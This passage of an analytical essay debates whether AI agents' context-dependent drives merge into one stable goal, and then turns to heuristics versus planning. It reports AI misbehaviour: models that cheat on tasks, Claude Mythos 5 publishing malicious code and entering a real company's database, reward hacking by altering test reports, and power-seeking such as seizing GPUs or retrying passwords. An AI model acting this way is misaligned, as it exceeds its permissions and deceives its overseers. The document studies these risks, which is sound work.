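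Ruthenis argues that such an agent would also pursue R single-mindedly. When resources are scarce, any effort it spends on something else reduces its reward, so training weakens every competing goal. Ruthenis accepts that none of this applies to simple tasks such as arithmetic, which a calculator can do without having any goals.

An agent's memory is also limited, so in a complex enough environment it can't store a drive for every situation and has to invent new ones as it goes along. Ruthenis thinks whatever invents them would have to rank above the drives, so that it could edit or suppress any that stopped leading to R.

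Critics answered that the part of the agent that does the inventing need not control the agent. A drive such as "in an unfamiliar place, think about how to get back to a familiar one" could use that part, store the result and continue as before. They also pointed out that if a collection of drives does well in every training environment, training has nothing to correct. And even if a single-goal agent would need no correction, small updates might never produce such an agent.

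Ruthenis replied that drives that always led to R would behave like a single goal. This holds only if the drives lead to R in every environment, including those left out of training. Ruthenis agreed that real training falls short of this ideal and may stop halfway, as it did with humans.

The cheese-seeking networks that Langosco and colleagues trained support part of the argument. Ruthenis predicts that enough variety would make such a network seek cheese instead of the corner where the cheese used to be, and the attraction to the corner did weaken once the cheese appeared over a large enough area. But the mazes contained little else for the network to pursue, so the result does not show that variety removes an agent's other drives.

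### How a preference for simplicity might produce one goal

Ngo proposes a mechanism called value systematization, in which an agent comes to represent its earlier values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. The agent does not need to discover what training rewarded for this to happen. Ngo models the process on scientific progress. Before Darwin, people had a vague idea that organisms suit their surroundings, and the theory of evolution both explained the idea and changed it. The clearest example in ethics is utilitarianism, which replaces many separate moral rules with the aim of maximising welfare.

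When an agent systematizes its values, the simpler value may conflict with some of the values it replaces. Ngo therefore describes a trade-off between simplicity and conservatism, the wish to keep the values one has. Utilitarians care a great deal about simplicity, but hardly anyone feels a need to systematize their tastes in food. Ngo expects advanced AI systems to be more conservative than people, since a large network has more room for separate values than a brain does. The danger is that a system that likes exploring, gaining access to tools and stockpiling resources might still conclude that it values power over the world.

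Simplicity can also make values narrower. Suppose an AI values resources of every kind and then trains for a long time in environments where money is the only resource. Wanting money earns as much reward there as wanting resources, and it may replace the broader value if it is simpler for the network to represent. Ngo calls this value concretization.

Ngo argues that an agent would want to systematize its values because separate rules are badly defined, and a capable mind will try to correct thinking that makes no sense. Separate rules don't determine what to do when they conflict, or settle questions such as what counts as lying. One reader objected that people usually act on whichever value feels stronger at the time. Another compared moral judgement to chess, where beginners learn a fixed value for each piece, while experts learn when those values are misleading and then learn exceptions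 to the exceptions. If moral skill develops in the same way, practice makes an agent's values more dependent on context.

Ruthenis once held a view very close to Ngo's but no longer assumes an important part of it, that agents will have an urge to systematize strong enough to overpower their other values. In the newer account, someone who cares about Alice and Bob and has to think about a whole country will aim for a strong economy because it helps Alice and Bob. An ideal agent would always treat the economy as a sub-goal, but humans forget that it is one and come to value it for itself. Ngo thinks this is only part of the explanation, because people who gain new understanding also see that their old values were unclear. If Ruthenis's newer account is right, an agent can reason at ever larger scales and keep its original values, adding sub-goals that serve them.

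### The exploitability argument

Another argument for absorption is that an agent whose wants change with the context is easy to exploit. In *Value Formation*, Ruthenis gives this as the basic reason for an agent to merge its drives. If different drives direct the planner at different times, the agent keeps undoing its own work. The planner may foresee this but be unable to prevent it without making the agent perform worse.

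Suppose an agent prefers a key to a coin in a blue room and a coin to a key in a green room, and will pay 1 token to swap for whichever it prefers. It starts with a coin and 100 tokens. A trader takes it to the blue room, where it pays to swap the coin for a key, and then to the green room, where it pays to swap back. After 50 rounds it has the coin and no tokens. Philosophers call such a series of trades a money pump.

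The general argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Unless an agent chooses as though it were maximising expected utility, there is a series of trades that it would accept and that would leave it with a sure loss of something it values.
2. Highly capable agents do not accept such trades.
3. Highly capable agents therefore choose as though they were maximising expected utility.

This falls short of a wrapper-mind, because the agent's utility function might still take account of context or change over time.

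The first premise is easy to mistake for a mathematical result. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent maximises expected utility if its preferences satisfy four axioms, but their theorem does not show that an agent must satisfy them. Money-pump arguments are meant to show that, and *There are no coherence theorems*, an online essay, stresses that they depend on substantive assumptions that may be false. According to the essay, philosophers usually conclude from these arguments that rationality requires a given axiom, whereas people in AI safety tend to conclude that advanced agents will satisfy it.

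One of the axioms, completeness, requires the agent to have a view on every pair of options, even if the view is that they are equally good. An agent with context-specific drives may not meet this requirement. In a room with no cues, for example, it may have no view on how a key compares with a coin. It could then swap a key and a token for a coin, and the coin for a key alone, losing a token. The agent can prevent this by never accepting anything worse than an option it has already turned down. It would then refuse the second swap without having to form a view on how keys compare with coins. But it would need to remember what it had turned down, which Langosco and colleagues' maze agents could not have done.

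Philosophers still disagree about whether an agent can escape money pumps by looking ahead or sticking to a plan. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Johan Gustafsson defends the arguments against both objections. Looking ahead defeats the standard money pump, but other versions exploit agents that look ahead. Gustafsson finds the arguments compelling for three of the four axioms of expected utility theory and nearly compelling for the fourth, continuity.

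The two-room example also assumes that a coin in the blue room is the same outcome as a coin in the green room. Someone who pays to heat a house in winter and cool it in summer ends the year with less money and the house at its original temperature, but nobody has exploited them. If the agent truly values a key in the blue room and a coin in the green one, it got what it paid for. The argument therefore gives an agent a reason to change only if, on reflection, it thinks the colour of the room should not matter.

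Even then, it does not have to merge all its drives. It could stop trading keys for coins, or refuse to reverse a swap on the same day. Being exploitable gives the agent a reason to change drives that repeatedly make it lose something it wants in every context, but no reason to change a habit like folding blankets.

### A researcher that could take more GPUs

Capability might also remove drives by giving the agent the habit of noticing and fixing its own weaknesses. The alignment researchers Jeremy Gillen and Matt MacDermott debated this in *Context-dependent consequentialism*. They use "consequentialist" to mean an agent that steers towards an outcome and finds new ways to reach it when obstacles appear. MacDermott thinks that a highly capable agent must pursue goals well, but that its goal can depend on the context. Gillen thinks that highly capable agents will have long-term goals that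 stay the same across contexts, and that context-dependent goals do not survive reflection.

Their main example is an AI doing a six-month machine learning research project. It could get more done by breaking into a server and using its GPUs. Gillen first thought MacDermott was imagining an agent with a rule against this. Gillen thought such an agent could be stable, but that instilling the rule would be as hard as instilling a goal.

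MacDermott instead had in mind that the AI might have learned research by imitating people and then learned to combine their methods in new ways. Taking over a server is not one of those methods, so the AI would not think of it, even if it knew how to do it. An AI does not have to plan with everything it knows. For example, it could choose chess moves by looking ahead but tell jokes by repeating ones it has heard.

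Gillen replied that research depends on finding out what one lacks and getting it. An AI that makes new discoveries must have learned this routine in thousands of settings, and a shortage of GPUs is one more such setting. Gillen claimed that in any truly original project, more than ten steps would differ more from the training data than breaking into the server would. MacDermott had no refutation and wanted time to think about it. Neither had a good measure of how different two situations are for a network.

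MacDermott later argued that whether an agent can use a piece of knowledge depends on how the agent stores it. For example, some language models can name Tom Cruise's mother but cannot name her son when given her name. Gillen accepted that a model may fail to find a particular fact, but expected it to keep searching, perhaps by listing a hundred related things.

They also disagreed about what makes an agent competent. MacDermott thinks a system improves mostly by storing more useful computation, as judgements and habits that work well together. For example, a chess program with well-trained estimates of each position beats one with a few hand-written rules, though both search in the same way. Gillen agrees that stored results are very useful, but thinks they help least with an obstacle the agent has never met, which is where research is hardest.

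#### Three imagined training runs

MacDermott proposed three cases to show that goals do not explain everything a competent agent does. In the first, training makes a model answer "blah" whenever the prompt contains "blah". MacDermott was more than 80% confident that the model would learn a simple rule for this rather than run its usual planning with "blah" as the goal. Gillen suggested that the model might instead find the word beautiful, fear punishment or feel a compulsion, since the same weights produce every answer. MacDermott eventually changed Gillen's mind about this case, because a single word is easy for a network to treat separately.

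The second model never uses the letter "g" in its written reasoning. MacDermott expected this to affect which ideas it considers. For example, it might use a technique called "graph aggregation" less often, although it has no goal of avoiding graphs. Gillen agreed that this could happen when a problem has many solutions, but said that when there is only one, training on hard problems would teach the model to find it despite the ban.

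In the third case, another model scores how closely the AI's reasoning resembles the research style of the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. MacDermott predicted that the AI would overlook some effective strategies. Gillen thought training could produce the style in many ways, including a bias in memory, habits or a great respect for Schmidhuber, and that each would carry over differently to new situations.

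Gillen concedes that training can give an agent tendencies that are not goals, but does not expect them to last. For example, after six months of working and reading other people's research, the agent might notice that it rarely has certain kinds of idea. It would then look for ideas more widely, or ask others how they get theirs and practise doing the same. If training had made the agent's original way of finding ideas one of its goals, Gillen thinks it would be much more likely to survive, even after the agent found that it was getting in the way.

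#### Where they stopped

Gillen and MacDermott published the dialogue unfinished, before discussing reflection directly. Gillen ended by guessing that MacDermott would say developers could train a model on examples in which it does not reflect, even where reflection would obviously help, and accept a somewhat less capable model in return for a safer one.

A reader hoped that an AI could be thoughtful enough to be useful without ever re-examining its values, like an accountant who works for the Nazis and thinks only about the accounts. Gillen doubted this, because anyone who solves hard problems has to reconsider strategies that fail. The reader replied that an agent could reconsider its methods without reconsidering its values. Gillen thought developers could block further reflection, but only if they understood the system's internals very well. The block would have to hold even after the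 agent had spent six months on an impossible problem, while the block was preventing it from finding a solution.

Gillen's argument works best for drives that obstruct whatever the agent is currently trying to do. If an agent's research style makes it miss discoveries, it has a reason to look for the cause, but it has no such reason to examine a harmless habit. The argument also doesn't show that the agent has only one goal. For example, an AI might correct every weakness that slows its research, then lose all interest in research when the project ends.

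### What could stop absorption

Some drives are triggered by thoughts about changing one's values, so they can block changes to themselves. Ruthenis's *Value Formation* gives the examples of a believer who refuses to consider a world without spirits and a person who rejects any train of thought that ends in hating their friends. An agent might also decide to stop merging its values at some point and live with the inconsistencies. Ruthenis thinks some people come to follow strict moral rules this way.

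Drives that can interfere like this have an advantage over those that cannot, even if the others are more useful. The warehouse robot's drive to visit the charger cannot protect itself this way, because only a low battery triggers it. Ruthenis expects self-protecting drives to be as likely in AI systems as in people, but supports this with the model rather than observations of networks.

The order in which an agent merges its drives can also decide which ones survive. Suppose the person who likes pictures of spiders and facts about them, but fears being near them, has all three drives at a strength of 1. If the person merges the two interests before meeting any real spiders, the combined liking has a strength of 2 and may outweigh the fear every time.

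A merged goal can separate again into the drives that formed it. Ruthenis imagines a religious person who loses their faith and so can no longer pursue what they valued most. They may remember that they first turned to God for a sense of purpose or for the company of other believers, and look for those elsewhere. They can do this only if they have kept the original drives or some record of them.

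Whether drives survive depends partly on whether the agent keeps learning, since older drives can fade in people but not in a network with fixed weights. But human drives also change with learning, so a drive can start responding to a new argument against it or interfere in new situations. Drives in a network with fixed weights cannot learn to respond to threats that the planner thinks up after training. Ruthenis suggests that a very capable agent of this kind might correct its bad mergers and arrive at the same goal whatever order it started in. In principle, someone could then predict that goal from the agent's weights and its model of the world.

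### Reasoning in writing

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they act, so a model with fixed weights can keep a conclusion about its own habits for as long as it can read the text. The conclusion may not control what the model does. Some of the models that Golechha and colleagues trained worked out how to solve a problem honestly and then cheated. In Anthropic's tests, reminders to stay within the task soon lost much of their effect on Claude Mythos 5. Those reminders came from the researchers, so they are only indirect evidence about conclusions that a model reaches by itself. Still, both results suggest that written conclusions compete with learned tendencies rather than simply replacing them.

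Gillen argues that when a model plans in writing, the plan comes from a process that runs on top of the network and may work in new situations where the network's own habits would fail. On this view, researchers cannot infer from a network's narrow habits that its planning is also narrow. MacDermott thinks the same kinds of learned patterns, including those models use in their writing, might be enough if executed more competently.

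In the online discussion *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?*, one participant thinks shard theory describes current language models fairly well, since they do not maximise anything or aim at reward. The participant expects models to start doing both as they become more intelligent and reflect more. The o3 snapshots that Højmark and colleagues studied did become more sensitive to what a grader rewards, but through further training rather than reflection.

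Another participant points out that shard theory may itself predict absorption. According to Lawrence Chan's summary, one of the theory's nine main theses is that the more agentic shards will seize power from the others. If that thesis is right, shard theory might describe only a stage that agents pass through.

### Whether an agent would keep a merged goal

Absorption produces a stable agent only if the agent then keeps its goal. The usual argument that it will is that an agent is less likely to achieve a goal it has given up, so it should protect its goals as a means to achieving them. Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler (2025) dispute this argument in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, arguing that giving up a goal is not a failure to take the means that rationality requires.

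In a simplified version of one of their examples, Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days. She will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a button on the first day. She paints all day and does not press it. On the second day she no longer wants the wall blue, and she leaves it unfinished. She does not seem to neglect a goal she has on either day.

A critic replied that Marian makes her mistake when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants a blue wall then, and keeping that goal is a necessary means to getting one. The three philosophers had anticipated this objection. They answered that rationality about means allows people to set themselves up to fail at a goal they will no longer have when the failure comes. The critic was not persuaded and held that neglecting the means is itself irrational, whether or not the agent ever fails at a goal it still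 has.

The dispute is easier to follow with two ways of scoring the future. Let V₀ be the agent's present values, V₁ and V₂ its values at later times, and s₁ and s₂ the states of the world at those times. The agent could maximise either of these:

E[V₀(s₁) + V₀(s₂) + …]

E[V₁(s₁) + V₂(s₂) + …]

An agent that uses the first formula judges the whole future by its present values. If a blue wall is worth 1 to Marian now, pressing the button scores 1 and not pressing it scores 0, so she presses it. An agent that uses the second formula judges each state by the values it will have at the time. It loses nothing by dropping the goal, and would have a reason to adopt goals that are very easy to achieve.

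The planners that alignment researchers usually describe use the first formula, so they would protect their goals. In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, Southan and colleagues claim only that an agent could drop a goal without being irrational about means. They do not deny that keeping a goal usually helps to achieve it, and they do not predict that AI systems will drop their goals. If they are right, whether a merged goal lasts depends on how the agent learned to evaluate the future during training, and intelligence alone does not guarantee that it will last.

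Context-specific drives complicate even the first formula, because the agent's present values depend on which drives are active. A robot whose charging drive can influence its planning might agree to delete the drive when its battery is full but refuse when the battery is low, because each time it judges the future by the values it has at that moment.

### Power-seeking without a single goal

Much of the interest in this dispute comes from the hope that an agent with context-dependent wants would be safer. nostalgebraist thinks that an AI without a wrapper might be uncertain about morality and open to persuasion, as people are. In a reply to the essay, Donald Hobson pointed out that most agents with changeable values would be nothing like people. For example, an AI might make as many paperclips as it can until it sees a walrus in a hat, and then switch to staples. Nobody could reason with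 this AI, even though its goal depends on the context.

The familiar worry about a misaligned AI is that it will seek power, because power helps with almost any goal. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that an AI guided by many competing heuristics could still respond to the usefulness of power, even if it has no overall goal for power to serve.

They first argue that a very capable AI will be able to plan, even if it learned by a model-free method. The method determines only how training changes the network, so the network can still learn to choose its actions by planning internally. An AI that plans can work out that more resources would help with its current task, whichever drive the task came from. This is Gillen's argument about the GPUs in another form.

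Their second argument applies even to an AI that cannot plan. Training keeps useful heuristics, and some of these are ways of gaining power. They suggest that many people would take control of humanity if they could do it safely, and that some of these people may be like this because they have learned to associate having power over others with getting what they want. They also cite a mathematical result by Turner and colleagues that seeking power is optimal for most reward functions.

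That result supports the second argument less than it might seem to, because it concerns optimal policies and training may never find one. A heuristic for gaining power also has to be learned in situations where gaining power earned reward. An AI without a planner could learn to try another password after a refusal, or to keep any access it has gained. Taking over a country would require many new steps in the right order, and the AI's drives would have no cue for most of them. Heuristics alone could therefore do serious damage in settings that resemble training, but a long, original plan seems to need a planner.

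However, an AI does not need a permanent goal to carry out such a plan. While trying to complete a single exercise, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious code and entered a real company's database. A goal that lasts for only one task can still lead to harmful steps if the task is hard enough and the agent plans well enough.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung accept that AI systems with limited goals, or with no single coherent goal, may be less inclined to seize power on a large scale, though nobody has yet confirmed this in complex environments. An AI that wants to maximise pleasure, for example, can always use more power, but one that wants to have fun tonight soon has enough. One research direction they suggest is building AI that follows heuristics and does not plan at all. On Gillen's account, such an AI could not do original research, because it would have no way around an obstacle it had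 never met.

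## When to follow a drive and when to plan afresh

An agent with both drives and a planner has to choose between them whenever a cue triggers a drive. If it can identify the drive and pause before acting, it needs to judge how closely the present situation matches the one that produced the drive, and whether its planner would do any better.

### Where intuition deserves trust

Psychologists have asked almost the same question about human experts. An experienced nurse's hunch resembles a learned drive because a cue prompts it without the nurse working through the consequences. Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), hold that such hunches deserve trust under two conditions. The environment must offer valid cues, meaning signs with a stable relation to what happens next, and the person must have had the chance to learn them through long practice with quick, clear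 feedback.

Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how confident judgments go wrong, while Gary Klein had studied fire commanders who decide well under pressure. They expected to disagree on many points but mostly agreed.

Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. In one study, they could detect life-threatening infections in babies before blood tests came back positive, though at first they could not explain how. Researchers asked them about specific cases and identified the signs they were using. Some of these signs had not yet appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. The same hunch could therefore mislead a nurse who moved to an adult ward.

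Practice doesn't help where there are no valid cues to learn. Publicly available information is unlikely to predict how well a particular stock will do, because the price would already reflect it. In Philip Tetlock's long study of political forecasting, experts predicted distant events no better than untrained newspaper readers. But a cue can be valid without being certain. A good poker player loses many hands but can still learn to recognise favourable bets.

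Feedback can also teach the wrong lesson. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of an early 20th-century physician who often sensed that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling the patient's tongue, did not wash his hands between patients, and so gave them the disease he had predicted.

An agent trained by reward usually gets plenty of practice and prompt feedback, so its drives are most likely to fail because a cue no longer predicts what it did in training. Every key could open a chest in Langosco and colleagues' training mazes, but at most half could in the test mazes, where the keys looked the same. The feedback also concerned only reward. If a grader rewards a model for altering test reports, the model gets better at altering them with practice, which is no reason to trust it when the goal is working software.

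Trust in one drive should not extend to related drives. Auditors can be expert at judging "hard" data such as unpaid invoices but much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is the norm.

The strength of an intuition is also a poor guide to whether it is right. Suppose a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people immediately think the ball costs 10 cents, though a quick check shows that it must cost 5. About half the students at MIT, Princeton and Harvard gave the wrong answer, as did about 90% at some less selective universities. Confidence often depends on whether the available information fits together, even when all of it is poor. A drive's activation strength can mislead in a similar way, since the delivery robot's drive to recharge is just as strong at a site where charging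 is pointless.

Experts are better at noticing that a situation is unusual than at telling which of their intuitions are sound. A good doctor may realise that a case fits no familiar pattern and begin a deliberate search for the diagnosis. The fire commanders Klein studied combined intuition with planning more routinely. They usually thought of a single plan, imagined carrying it out, and changed it if they foresaw a problem. An agent could check the action a drive prompts in the same way, which takes much less work than comparing every possible action.

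### When a simple rule beats a fuller calculation

Following a drive takes less computation than planning afresh, and it may sometimes be more accurate. *Homo Heuristicus* (Gigerenzer and Brighton, 2009) argues that a simple rule can be more accurate than a fuller calculation even when there is no limit on time or information.

Their main example is take-the-best, a rule for guessing which of two things scores higher on some measure. To guess which of two cities is larger, it starts with the most reliable cue, perhaps whether a city has a top-league football team. If only one city has such a team, the rule picks that city and ignores the remaining cues. If both or neither have one, it moves on to the next most reliable cue.

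Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein compared take-the-best with multiple regression, a standard statistical method that weighs all the cues together. They used 20 real data sets, on questions such as which of two Chicago schools had the higher dropout rate. Each method learned from one half of the data and predicted the other half. Take-the-best used 2.4 cues on average and regression used 7.7, yet take-the-best predicted more accurately. When Gigerenzer's team asked experienced decision theorists to guess the result, they consistently expected take-the-best to do 5 to 10 percentage points worse.

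The explanation lies in how prediction errors arise:

total error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is the error that would remain after averaging a method's predictions over many samples of data. Variance measures how much the prediction changes from one sample to another, and noise is the part of the error that no method can predict. A flexible method can have low bias but high variance, because it also fits the random variation in its sample. Gigerenzer and Brighton illustrate this with curves fitted to 30 noisy temperature readings. The true pattern was a cubic curve, which a quadratic cannot match. The quadratic still predicted better on average than a degree-10 polynomial, which could match the true curve but also fitted the noise.

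At a new site, a drive learned elsewhere can be biased, while a planner may have too few measurements for a reliable estimate. Suppose a robot's drive reflects a battery that lasts 60 minutes after the gauge reaches half, but the true average at the new site is 57. The drive's bias is 3 minutes, or 9 when squared. The planner averages the times it has measured at the new site, which vary with a standard deviation of 10 minutes. After 5 measurements, the variance of its estimate is 100/5 = 20, so the drive is the better guide. After 12, the variance is about 8.3, and the planner is slightly better.

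Fixed rules also have the advantage of consistency. Kahneman and Klein describe an experiment by Lewis Goldberg in which 29 clinicians diagnosed patients from personality tests. Goldberg fitted a simple formula to each clinician's judgments, then gave the clinicians and their formulas new cases. The formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they were based on. They always treated the same information in the same way, though they contained no knowledge that the clinicians lacked.

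Simple rules don't always do better. Gigerenzer and Brighton compared take-the-best with a version that also takes into account how the cues depend on one another. The simpler rule did better in one artificial environment and worse in another, even though it had no bias in the second. The ranking of two methods can also reverse as data accumulate, so a drive that deserves trust on a robot's first day at a site may not deserve it a month later.

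### Letting the more certain system decide

The comparison of errors suggests giving control to whichever system is less uncertain. In *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (2005), Daw, Niv and Dayan proposed that the brain does this. Their model has a planner and a store of values learned from past reward. Like a drive, a stored value favours an action without representing what the action leads to.

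Each system estimates how much an action is worth and how uncertain that estimate is. The agent uses

- the planner's estimate, if Var(planner) < Var(stored value)
- the stored value, otherwise

where Var is the variance of the estimate. This uncertainty differs from risk. An agent that knows a lever pays out exactly half the time faces a risky outcome, but it is not uncertain about the lever's value.

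Early in training, the planner's estimates are more certain than stored values, because the planner can apply each new experience to every action at once, while stored values update more slowly. But a real planner has to approximate, so each step of its search adds some error that practice does not remove.

For example, suppose a well-trained planner's variance is 0.5 plus 0.5 for each step it looks ahead, and the stored value's variance is 1.2. The planner's estimate is more certain than the stored value one step from the reward, where its variance is 1.0, and less certain two steps away, where its variance is 1.5. The rule therefore uses the planner near the reward and the stored value further away.

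Simulated rats that had to press a lever and then go to a food tray behaved in this way. After long training, the stored values controlled the lever press, so the rats kept pressing when the food lost its value. The planner still controlled the visit to the tray, which was one step closer to the food. When the task had two actions and two kinds of food, the rats had less relevant experience with each action, and the planner kept control of the lever press as well.

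The model's results for lever pressing match experiments with rats. The evidence about the tray is weaker, because in the experiment that Daw and colleagues cite, the difference was significant only after pooling several groups of animals. The model also predicts that long training should make people's responses more habitual, but most human experiments found no such effect.

The rule has a more basic weakness as advice for an agent. The stored value's certainty comes from training and doesn't measure how closely the present situation resembles training. After long practice, a simulated rat keeps pressing for worthless food because the stored value is very certain but out of date. The model allows for the possibility that tasks change, which keeps certainty from becoming complete, but it doesn't include a check for signs that a change has happened.

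An agent could correct this by counting its doubt about the situation as part of the drive's uncertainty. Suppose the drive's estimate of what a trip to the charger is worth has a variance of 1 at familiar kinds of site, and the planner's has a variance of 4. The drive should win. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the site is of another kind, where the trip is worth 8 minutes less. The variance of the drive's estimate becomes

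1 + 0.9 × 0.1 × 8² = 6.76

and control should pass to the planner. A small doubt about the site can thus outweigh a great deal of practice.

### What a check is worth

Comparing uncertainties does not tell an agent whether to spend time reducing them. The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald set out a way to decide this in their 1991 book *Do the Right Thing*. They treated thinking as an action with costs and benefits of its own:

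value of a computation = expected improvement in the choice − cost of the time it takes

In *Rational Metareasoning, Chapter 3*, a summary of part of the book, Liu (1999) says that an agent should skip computations that take more time than they are worth and computations that cannot make a difference. The answer to a question has no value for the decision if the agent would do the same thing either way.

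Deciding how to think also takes time. In *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, Horvitz and Breese (1990) note that an agent cannot use the same resources both to plan its reasoning and to carry out the solution, so they treat how to divide resources between the two as a problem in itself.

The charging robot's choice is simple enough to calculate. The robot arrives at an unfamiliar warehouse, and its battery gauge falls to half. A detour to the charger takes 2 minutes, and running flat delays the robot by 30. The robot can also take 1 minute to check whether the floor has charging coils. Let p be the chance that the site resembles the training site, where a robot that skips the detour runs flat. At any other site, coils keep the battery charged and the detour is useless. Assume that the check is always accurate.

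Following the drive adds 2 minutes whatever the site is like. Ignoring it adds 30 minutes with probability p, or 30p minutes on average. Checking adds 1 minute, plus the 2-minute detour if the site needs it, or 1 + 2p minutes on average.

| p | Follow the drive | Ignore it | Check first | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 2 | 0.6 | 1.04 | Ignore |
| 0.2 | 2 | 6 | 1.4 | Check |
| 0.6 | 2 | 18 | 2.2 | Follow |

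Following the drive is better than checking when 2 < 1 + 2p, which means p is above 0.5. Ignoring the drive is better than checking when 30p < 1 + 2p, which means p is below 1/28, or about 0.036. The robot should check when p is between those values.

Russell and Wefald's principle leads to the same answers. At p = 0.2, a robot that could not check would follow the drive. A check takes 1 minute and has an 80% chance of saving the robot the 2-minute detour, so it saves 1.6 minutes on average and is worthwhile. At p = 0.6, the average saving is only 0.8 minutes, which is less than the check takes, so the robot should not check.

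The robot should sometimes follow a drive that it thinks is probably useless. At p = 0.1, it is 90% sure that the detour is pointless. If it can't check, following the drive adds 2 minutes, while ignoring it adds 3 on average. An agent that dropped any drive it believed was more likely wrong than right would do badly here, because wrongly ignoring the drive loses much more time than wrongly following it.

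A check is more useful when the robot can use the answer again. Suppose its battery will drop to half charge ten times at this site. Following the drive each time takes 20 minutes in total, while checking once and acting on the answer takes an average of 1 + 20p minutes, so the robot should now follow the drive without checking only if p is above 0.95. The lower limit stays at about 0.036 because a robot that ignores the drive also learns what kind of site it is in, by whether it runs flat. A robot that always charges never learns this, just as Solomon's dogs never found out that the shocks had stopped.

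### Learning which problems need thought

The calculation assumes that the robot already knows p and all the costs. A full analysis before every decision would often take longer than the most careful method of deciding. It could also lead to an endless regress, in which the agent reasons about how to reason about how to reason.

Lieder and Griffiths, in *Strategy Selection as Rational Metareasoning* (2017), suggest that people avoid this problem by learning from experience. On their account, people notice a few easily seen features of a problem and use them to predict how well each strategy would work and how long it would take. They then favour the strategy with the highest

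predicted reward − c × predicted time

where c is what a unit of time is worth to them. In the model, each prediction is a weighted sum of the features, and the weights improve with practice. The model also occasionally tries a strategy whose performance is still uncertain, since one that looks poor at first may turn out to be better.

In the first experiment, 100 people learned two ways to sort a list of numbers. Cocktail sort is quick for short or nearly sorted lists, and merge sort is better for long lists in nearly reverse order. After practising both, participants chose a method for each new list. They chose merge sort for 82% of the long, nearly reversed lists but only 30% of the long, nearly sorted ones. 83% of participants chose merge sort more often when it was the better method. In simulations, the model did so 70.5% of the time.

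Most older theories failed this test. Some assume that people learn which strategy works best on average. Cocktail sort had been faster on most of the practice lists, so such a learner would wrongly choose it for the long reversed lists too. This learner resembles an agent that trusts a drive everywhere because it has usually worked.

The next two experiments tested whether people learn how much to deliberate. In one, 100 people chose between gambles under time limits that made careful study not worthwhile. The share of problems in which they looked at any payoffs fell from 37% to 19%. Their average winnings per decision did not change significantly, so they earned more per minute.

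People might have been getting bored, so the next experiment reversed the incentives. It removed the easy winnings, so small gambles that had not been worth studying became the only way to win anything. Participants examined the payoffs in 49% of these gambles at first and in 59% later. They also slowed from about 13 decisions a minute to 8 and won more on the gambles they studied. Boredom is therefore an unlikely explanation, although Lieder and Griffiths had excluded 57 of the 201 participants for failing an attention check.

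In an older experiment, people made 168 investment choices in an environment that consistently favoured one strategy. A theory in which people learn only each strategy's average success fitted those choices better than the feature-based model, with about half the squared error. Features are little help when the same strategy is always best. In simulations where half the problems needed one strategy and half the other, learning from averages did no better than chance, while learning from features got more than 60% right.

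More recent work adds some deliberation at the moment of choice. Mills, Gershman and Tenenbaum (2025), in *Strategy selection in complex tasks*, had people play a video game in which they crossed a grid of moving coloured tiles under complicated rules about the order of colours. Players soon found shortcuts, such as stepping only on red tiles, and switched to others when the game began to favour them. A model that combines learned preferences with a limited amount of fresh evaluation fitted their behaviour better than one based on learning alone. The charging robot could likewise learn which sites usually need the detour and check only the doubtful ones.

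Lieder, Plunkett and colleagues (2014) also used the approach to choose sorting algorithms for a computer, and it outperformed existing methods (*Algorithm selection by rational metareasoning as a model of human strategy selection*). A language model faces a similar choice when it can either answer at once or reason at length first. It could learn which features of a question predict that more reasoning will change the answer, but only for the kinds of question it had practised on.

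### When the rule misleads

The robot has to estimate p, and it may be wrong. Uncertainty alone does no harm in a single decision. If p is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9, the average time lost under each of the three options is the same as if p were 0.5. Systematic mistakes are more serious. Suppose the true value is 0.2, so that the robot would lose 1.4 minutes on average by checking. If it estimates p at 0.6, it follows the drive and loses an average of 0.6 minutes more than it would by checking. If it estimates p at 0.02, it ignores the drive and loses 4.6 minutes more.

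A robot that has low confidence in its estimates should therefore lean towards this drive, because following it sacrifices little and ignoring it can lead to large losses. The same robot should lean against a drive that could cause serious damage when followed, such as a tendency to get past any obstacle by any available means.

#### Familiar appearances

An unfamiliar situation may look familiar. Suppose half of all new warehouses work like the training site and the other half have coils hidden under the floor. If 90% of the warehouses with coils look just like the training site, then a familiar appearance tells the robot very little:

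p = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9) ≈ 0.53

The robot follows the drive without checking, and it is wrong almost half the time. An unfamiliar appearance can also mislead it. A warehouse with red walls looks new, but their colour doesn't affect the battery.

So general resemblance to training is a poor measure of p. The robot needs to know whether the particular regularity behind the drive still holds. In the maze, an agent that counted keys and chests could tell when to stop collecting keys, but only if it knew that the ratio between them mattered.

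Noticing a difference also doesn't help unless the agent acts on it. Stronger signs that the internet was real made Claude Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge that it might be real, but no less likely to take the next step in its plan.

#### Disasters that have not happened yet

Experience can make ignoring a drive look safer than it is. Suppose that skipping the charge at some site has a 1% chance of damaging the battery, which would lose the robot 1,000 minutes. Skipping then loses 10 minutes on average, five times as long as the detour takes. But a robot that skips 50 times has a 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%, chance of seeing no damage. It would probably conclude that following the drive was a waste of time.

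The planner does not get the quick, clear feedback that Kahneman and Klein require for sound judgment here. The drive may have been learned from better feedback. If training covered thousands of robots over several years, it included many damaged batteries, and the drive may reflect that experience even though the planner has no record of it. Before dropping a drive that seems to have no purpose, an agent should ask whether its own experience is long enough to have revealed one.

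The same argument can't justify every drive that seems useless. If damage was just as rare in training and training was short, the drive contains no more information about the damage than the planner has. An agent that assumed each of its habits prevented some unseen disaster could never drop any of them.

#### A planner with a worse model

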